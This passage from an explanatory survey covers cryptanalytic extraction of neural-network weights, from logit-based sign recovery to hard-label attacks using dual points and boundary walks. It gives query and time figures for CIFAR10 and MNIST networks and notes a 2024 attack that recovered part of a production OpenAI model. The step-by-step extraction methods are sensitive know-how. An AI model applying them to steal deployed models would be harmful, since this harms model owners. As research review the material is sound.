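The wiggle is unreliable in the last hidden layer. No later neurons switch, so the coefficients never vary, and a neuron with an unfavourable coefficient would give the wrong answer at every point. But fixed coefficients also allow another method. The attacker takes the output a small step to either side of a critical point, adds the two values, and subtracts twice the output at the point itself. This second difference measures how sharply the output bends. The bend is the same whichever side the neuron is active on, so the attacker can find the coefficient without knowing the neuron's sign. Each random input then gives a linear equation in which the signs are the main unknowns, and solving a few hundred of these gives every sign in the layer.

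### The CIFAR10 test

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tried these methods on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and 1,249,802 parameters, trained on CIFAR10. The network classified 52% of test images correctly, which is normal for a plain network like this but far below the best image classifiers.

| Hidden layers | Method | Time per layer | Queries per layer | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
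| 1–2 | System of equations | 16 s | 257 | 0 |
| 3–7 | Neuron wiggle | 234 s on 256 cores | at least 153,600 | 3 of 1,280 |
| 8 | Second differences | 189 s | 266 | 0 |

The 234 seconds is the average time for one neuron, so a whole layer takes that long only if 256 cores work in parallel. A single core would need almost 17 hours per layer. The paper's estimated total of about 30 minutes is also for a 256-core computer, and seems to be based on roughly four minutes for each of the eight layers. The times in the table add up to about 23 minutes.

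All three wrong signs were in layer 7 and were decided by narrow majorities. In one case, 105 points indicated the wrong sign and 95 the right one. Canales-Martínez and colleagues recommended retesting the least certain tenth of neurons and expected that using additional critical points would correct the errors.

The test covered only the signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had every signature, relying on the 2020 method to supply them, but nobody had shown that method working on a network this deep. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) nevertheless describes the work as demonstrating the extraction of a 1.2-million-parameter network.

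### Signatures become the bottleneck

Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, combined the two stages in one program and timed them. Recovering the signs took much less time than recovering the signatures. For the second layer of one MNIST network with 64 neurons per layer, the signs took about 7 seconds and the signatures about 77 minutes. The signature time also depended heavily on the random start of training, and was only about 8 minutes for another network of the same shape.

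Their improved program extracted a 16,721-parameter MNIST network with two hidden layers in 98 minutes. Depth was a much bigger obstacle than the number of parameters. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, they stopped the attack on layer 4 after 36 hours, when it had found 6 of the layer's 16 signatures. An attempt on layer 8 found none in the same time.

Foerster and colleagues also found that testing more critical points did not help recover the difficult signs, and accuracy stopped improving after about 15 to 25 points per neuron. The difficult neurons had weights close to those of other neurons in the layer, so a wiggle aimed at one also affected the others. If the effects on those other neurons counteract the effect on the target at most critical points, the majority vote will give the wrong sign, and testing more points will only make that sign look more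 certain.

A single wrong sign makes signature recovery fail in the next layer, so the three errors in layer 7 of the CIFAR10 network would have blocked a full attack unless the attacker found and fixed them. Foerster and colleagues suggest trying every combination of the doubtful signs to see which one lets the next layer's extraction succeed. They found at most 10 doubtful or wrong signs in the networks they checked, giving up to 1,024 combinations. Testing them all is feasible, but it brings back the exponential search on a small scale.

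### The first complete extractions of deep networks

In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) traced the failure at depth to two flaws in the signature method. The first comes from the same loss of control that makes signs difficult to recover. If two neurons are on in layer 1 and three in layer 2, the attacker can move layer 2's output in only two independent directions but has to find three weights for a neuron in layer 3. Infinitely many sets of weights fit, and the 2020 method may return a wrong one. In one eight-layer MNIST network, only about 6% of the critical points in layer 4 had a unique solution.

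Liu and colleagues keep the full set of possible weights from each critical point. A neuron's true weights must belong to every set from that neuron, so the researchers look for the overlap between two of those sets. This made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable.

The other flaw was the belief that deeper neurons would give inconsistent signatures. If two critical points of a deeper neuron have the same pattern of on and off neurons in the layers between, those layers act as the same linear map at both points. The two signatures then match, and the deeper neuron appears to belong to the target layer. To detect such neurons, Liu and colleagues follow the surface on which the neuron switches on or off. A bend that the recovered layers don't predict must come from an unrecovered neuron, so the surface belongs to a deeper layer.

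They also combined the wiggle with the system of equations. The wiggle's most confident answers identify neurons that are off at a chosen input, so their coefficients must be zero. Removing those unknowns leaves a system small enough to solve for the doubtful neurons. On the Eurocrypt CIFAR10 network, the wiggle alone made 15 errors when Liu and colleagues capped the number of critical points, while the combined method made none. The wiggle did much worse on an MNIST network with eight neurons per layer. It got five of the eight signs right in each of three layers, barely better than guessing. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had warned that narrow layers would be difficult, since weight vectors are less likely to be nearly perpendicular in few dimensions.

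With these changes, Liu and colleagues ran the whole attack from start to finish on networks with eight hidden layers.

| Network | Neurons per hidden layer | Time | Queries | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8 | 19.5 hours | about 930 million | 73% |
| MNIST | 8 | 1.8 hours | about 300 million | 75% |
| MNIST | 16 | stopped at layer 7 | – | – |

An input is "covered" if the network's output for it doesn't depend on any weight that the attack missed. For CIFAR10, the attack recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, yet covered only 73% of inputs. Nearly all the weights are in the first layer, so missing a few in a narrow later layer barely lowers the percentage recovered but affects many inputs. The inputs are random points with coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000, so the coverage figures don't measure how well the copy would handle real photographs.

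These are the first complete extractions in polynomial time, but the CIFAR10 network has only about 25,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as the network in the Eurocrypt test. Rounding errors were still the main obstacle. In the 16-neuron network, the attack found 12 of the 16 signatures in layer 7, but they were too imprecise for it to continue.

### Other networks and unknown architectures

Carlini and colleagues called the use of ReLUs the only fundamental assumption of their attack. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) began to relax this assumption in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*. A PReLU multiplies negative values by a learned slope instead of replacing them with zero. It still has a kink at zero, but the neuron contributes to the output on both sides of it. Chen and colleagues tested their attack on networks including some trained on MNIST, and extended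 it to cases where the attacker sees only the few highest class probabilities.

Smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models, have no kinks. But as with the ReLU, their outputs for v and −v differ by exactly v. Reversing a neuron's sign therefore changes its output only by a linear amount, which other parts of the network may be able to absorb, so the sign is ambiguous here too. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* uses this symmetry to attack a GLU block, a component of many language models that multiplies two branches together. The attack compares the block's outputs for an input and its negative. It targets the block in isolation, which is much easier than reaching it through the layers of a complete language model.

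Canales-Martínez and colleagues had said their attack would work unchanged on convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. Many of these networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window and so hides the kinks of the other neurons. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026) handles this by using two kinds of critical point, those where a neuron's input is zero and pooling selects its output, and those where two neurons in a window tie for the largest value. The attacker can work out the kernel from the slope change at a tie, which gives the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel.

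In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), Shen, Chen and colleagues also drop the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture. They guess each layer's width, starting from one neuron and counting up. If a guess is three too high, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in three zeros, because the three extra neurons don't exist. They ran complete attacks on a range of fully connected ReLU networks, including ones that widen after the input.

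In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) inferred a convolutional network's architecture from its recovered weight vectors. The positions of the nonzero entries show which patch of the image each neuron takes as input, and therefore the size of the kernel and how far it moves at each step. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested, with only a few more queries than the weights alone required.

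## Recovering a network's weights from its labels alone

The attacks on numeric outputs work by finding kinks in a network's scores. An obvious defence, which Canales-Martínez, Shamir and their co-authors themselves described in 2024, is to return only the name of the winning class. As the toy network showed, an attacker in this hard-label setting may not notice crossing the surface where a neuron switches. At an ordinary point on the decision boundary, the attacker learns that the top two logits are equal, but nothing about the neurons inside.

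Eric Baum posed the problem in the early 1990s. His algorithm chose inputs, read their labels and provably learned to imitate networks of up to four neurons, and he had preliminary evidence that it might work for up to 200. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, set out to recover the weights themselves. They used points on the decision boundary to find each neuron's signature, then tried every combination of signs. Their attack took several hours on a single processor core, but it handled only two-class networks with certain architectures, and its largest targets had four neurons in two hidden layers. Trying every combination is feasible for four neurons, which have only 16 possible combinations of signs, but not for a layer of 256 neurons.

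### Following the boundary until it bends

At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini and colleagues, now including Shamir, presented a method that avoids this search. It relies on dual points, where a neuron's switching bends the decision boundary. In the toy network, an attacker who follows the boundary along x₂ = 2 reaches one at (1, 2), where the boundary turns downward. Finding a dual point takes only labels:

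1. Pick two random inputs with different labels. Repeatedly halve the line between them to close in on the point where the label changes.
2. Step away from that point in a random direction and search for the boundary again, which gives a second boundary point.
3. Extend the line through the two points. It stays on the boundary while the boundary is flat and leaves it at the bend.

The attacker then measures the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, on each side of the bend. They move a tiny distance along one input and search for how far they must move along another to return to the boundary. These two distances give the ratio of two coordinates of the normal. Repeating this for the other inputs gives the whole normal except for its length.

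An attacker with logits could subtract the slopes on the two sides of a kink to get a multiple of the neuron's weights. With only labels, the same subtraction would work if the two normals were correctly scaled, but the attacker doesn't know their lengths and so doesn't know how to scale them.

Carlini and colleagues solve this with geometry. If the network has three inputs, the two flat pieces of boundary meet in a line, and that line lies in the plane where the neuron switches. The plane could be at any angle around the line. A second dual point of the same neuron gives another line, and only one plane contains both. For example, a first-layer neuron with weights (1, 2, 0) might produce these bends:

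| | Normal on one side | Normal on the other | Direction of the line where they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dual point | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 1) | (−2, 1, 2) |
| Second dual point | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 3, 1) | (−2, 1, −1) |

The only direction perpendicular to both lines is (1, 2, 0), up to a multiplier, so this is the signature. The method is the same with 3,072 inputs, where the "lines" have 3,070 dimensions and the "plane" has 3,071.

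The attacker also needs to know which dual points belong to the same neuron. Two unrelated lines in space almost never lie in one plane, so if two lines do, they very probably come from the same neuron. In deeper layers, the attacker first maps the points through the layers already recovered. Neurons that are off hide some of the weights, as in the attacks on logits, so the attacker needs more points to recover each signature. Numerical errors occasionally led the attack to match points from different neurons, but checking the points in threes removed every false match.

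### Which side reaches the next bend first

The neuron wiggle finds a neuron's sign by comparing changes in the output, which an attacker who sees only labels can't measure. Carlini and colleagues compare distances instead. From a dual point, the attacker walks along the decision boundary in both directions, moving as directly as possible away from the surface where the target neuron switches. On its active side, the target passes its changes on to later layers. Neurons in those layers therefore tend to change faster than on the inactive side, so one of them should switch sooner and bend the boundary again. The side with the shorter distance to the next bend is probably the active one.

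The attacker uses only bends from later layers. They can recognise and ignore bends from earlier layers because they already know those layers' weights. The last hidden layer has no later neurons, so there the attacker measures the distance to another decision boundary instead.

By a rough estimate, the layer's total change should be about 1.4 times as long with the target neuron on as with it off, whatever the layer's width. Suppose a step changes the target by ε and each of about d other neurons in its layer by ε/√d. With the target off, the total change has length √(d × ε²/d) = ε. With the target on, it is √(ε² + ε²), or about 1.4ε. Carlini and colleagues measured a ratio of about 1.2 in practice.

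Since the rule fails at some dual points, the attacker takes a vote over many of them. If neither side had a real advantage, each would get about half the votes. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability α that N independent votes would favour a given side by at least δ more than half:

α ≤ exp(−2δ²N), so N ≥ ln(1/α) / (2δ²) votes are enough.

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6.

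| Share of votes for one side | δ | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 922 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 103 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 10 |

Carlini and colleagues round these to 1,000, 100 and 10. Because δ is squared, an advantage one third as large needs nine times as many votes.

The bound covers only errors due to chance. If a neuron's neighbours consistently skewed its votes the wrong way, more votes would make the wrong answer look more certain, as Foerster and colleagues found with the wiggle. Carlini and colleagues checked for this using the true weights and found that the votes tended toward the right answer for every neuron. Even for the worst neuron, later neurons changed faster on the active side at 59% of the points.

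### The CIFAR10 test

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR10 network with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons, in three layers of 256 and one of 64. They recovered the weights, usually to at least 18 bits of precision (about one part in 260,000), and got every sign right. Thirteen neurons needed a second run with new points because the first vote was too close. Some neurons were almost always off, so the later layers could require millions of dual points, compared with a few thousand for the early layers.

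On a 256-core computer, recovering the signatures took about 16 hours, with help from graphics processors, and the signs took an estimated 8.5 hours. These times depend on several shortcuts:

- **Clustering.** The signature time leaves out the work of sorting dual points by neuron. Comparing a million points with one another would take weeks without optimisation, although Carlini and colleagues confirmed afterwards that the method works.
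- **Gradients.** They calculated the boundary's normals from the network's known weights instead of measuring them with label queries.
- **Earlier layers.** They assumed that every earlier layer had already been recovered perfectly, so errors could not build up with depth.
- **Starting points for the signs.** The sign test began with points and normals supplied in advance, so the 8.5 hours covers only the walks along the boundary.

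The test is good evidence that the individual steps work on a large network when their inputs are clean. But an outsider with only labels could not have extracted this network in a day, and Carlini and colleagues left for future work a complete attack that uses only queries.

### Complete attacks on small networks

They later added such an attack to the version of their paper on ePrint, a preprint archive for cryptography. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes the attack's target as an artificial network with 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs. Its designers built it without training it on data, making the weight vectors in each hidden layer perpendicular to one another and adjusting the biases so that each neuron was on for about half of the sampled inputs.

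This design makes the signs much easier to find. The attacker can look for dual points where every neuron in the earlier layers is active, which are hard to find in ordinary networks. Moving from such a point on the target neuron's inactive side changes nothing in the later layers until an earlier neuron switches, so if a later neuron switches first, the attacker must be on the active side. The revised paper's CIFAR10 experiments still use the known weights.

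Walking along the boundary is difficult with labels alone. Small errors in a normal can look like bends, large steps can skip a real bend, and the attacker has to measure a new normal whenever an earlier neuron switches. Ito and colleagues avoid the walk by reusing the normals collected for the signatures. The normal on the active side contains an extra component along the target neuron's weight vector. Its sign and size vary across dual points, so the angle between the normal and the signature varies more on the active side.

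They measure this with the cosine of the angle, after correcting for distortion by earlier layers and for weight vectors that cluster in similar directions. For a layer of width d, they estimate that the variance of the cosine is about 2/d on the inactive side and 6/d on the active side. The attacker compares the squared cosines on the two sides, which differ by 4/d on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.9/d at each point. For the average difference to be three standard errors above zero, the attacker needs (3 × 8.9/4)², or about 45 points, regardless of the layer's width.

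With 50 points per neuron, this method got 506 of 510 signs right in layers 2 to 5 of an MNIST network with 128 neurons per layer, and a further check corrected the other four. The older boundary walk got 337 right from the same points, but it was at a disadvantage because its designers recommended 100 to 1,000 points. The new method also needs no extra queries.

Recovering signatures from labels can also fail in deep layers, where many dual points can lie on the same flat piece of decision boundary. The attack may then mistake that piece for the surface where a neuron switches on or off. To guard against this, Ito and colleagues reject a candidate signature if it matches boundary normals they have already measured.

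They then ran complete black-box attacks on four trained networks, each with 784 inputs and 16 neurons per hidden layer. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small images of clothing.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement with the original's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

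The attacks recovered every neuron except a few that were active on at most 1% of random inputs. Agreement was also measured on random inputs, so it may differ on real images. These results are still stronger evidence of a working attack than the much larger CIFAR10 test, because the networks were trained and the attacker used only their labels.

Collecting dual points took nearly all the queries, at roughly 265,000 per point. Each point needs two normals of 784 coordinates each, and nearly every coordinate takes its own search.

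Other researchers are working on the clustering step and on different architectures. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work of clustering n dual points in a layer of width d grows as n²d³, and reformulates the geometric attack as algebra to reduce that work. *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) extends the hard-label attack to image networks.

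### Whether the attack really takes polynomial time

All these attacks depend on finding inputs where a neuron switches on or off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that some neurons in deep networks switch so rarely that the number of queries needed to find their dual points grows exponentially with depth. If so, the attack by Carlini and colleagues would not always run in polynomial time.

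A neuron that is practically always off is harmless because it contributes nothing to the output, but a persistent neuron, which is practically always on, does contribute. For example, if x stays between −10 and 10, a neuron that computes max(0, x + 1,000) always outputs x + 1,000. It never produces a bend, but later layers still depend on its value.

Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They measured how often each neuron was on for random inputs. The lowest probabilities of being on and of being off in each layer both fell roughly exponentially with depth. They also collected a million dual points from each network and found that neurons in the tenth layer appeared among these points roughly in proportion to how often they switched, so a neuron that almost never switches would almost never appear.

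Missing one persistent neuron can damage the rest of the attack. When Ito and colleagues left one out of the ninth layer, the weight vectors recovered in the tenth pointed in slightly wrong directions. Using more dual points reduced the error at first, but then it levelled off. The error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the target's width.

Carlini and colleagues had acknowledged that their attack could fail if a neuron did not help shape the decision boundary, but considered this unlikely in normally trained networks. Ito and colleagues describe them as believing that persistent neurons are rare. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found no persistent neurons in their network with eight hidden layers, and Ito and colleagues found none in the small networks they later extracted.

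These observations are compatible with the 20-layer results, since persistent neurons may be rare in shallow networks and common enough in deep ones to stop the attack. But "polynomial time" describes how the work grows as networks get larger, so a few successes at small depths can't establish it. The evidence for exponential growth is also limited, because it comes from measurements on plain, fully connected networks trained on two simple datasets and is not a proof about trained networks in general.

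Ito and colleagues also propose a fix called cross-layer extraction. A persistent neuron never cuts off its input, so its weights pass straight into the next layer. Suppose it computes 2u + 3v plus a constant, where u and v are outputs of the previous layer. A neuron in the next layer multiplies that result by 5 and adds 4q, where q comes from an ordinary neuron, for a total of 10u + 15v + 4q plus a constant. The attacker can recover the ratios between 10, 15 and 4 from the places where this later neuron switches, and the ratio of 10 to 15 gives the persistent neuron's signature.

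If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker recovers only a mixture of their weights. The attacker can't separate them but doesn't need to, because the next layer can compensate for any equivalent mixture. Ito and colleagues tested this on the fourth layer of three MNIST networks, where that layer had 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons. The directions they recovered matched the true ones to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸.

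The repair replaces the goal of recovering the exact weights with a weaker one, which is sensible for someone who wants a working copy. The copy treats persistent neurons as having no ReLU, so it can give a different answer when an input switches one off. If k neurons each leave their usual state with probability at most ε, the copy matches the original network with probability at least 1 − kε. Ito and colleagues stress that their analysis, like the original attack, ignores the rounding errors that accumulate with depth.

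### How far this is from deployed systems

The networks in these experiments differ greatly from commercial AI systems. Modern language models are transformers, which use smooth functions and multiply together quantities that both depend on the input. Their decision boundaries are generally curved, so an attacker has no flat pieces to intersect. Their input is text, which consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words) and so can't be changed by tiny amounts. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random may also give different answers to the same question.

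Image classifiers fit the attack's assumptions better, but ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels. If the service accepts only such files, the attacker can't make the tiny changes needed to measure a normal. Many deployed networks also calculate with 16 bits or fewer, while these attacks rely on 64. Carlini and colleagues point out that greater precision reduces rounding errors exponentially while increasing computation only polynomially, but the network's owner chooses the precision.

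The number of queries would be a barrier even without these differences. The six-layer networks that Ito and colleagues extracted have only 14,090 parameters. At 1,000 queries per second, 106 billion queries would take more than three years, and a service that limits or charges for queries could easily notice them.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and a different group of co-authors recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Their attack used score information that the service exposed, not just labels. OpenAI has since retired both models, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.
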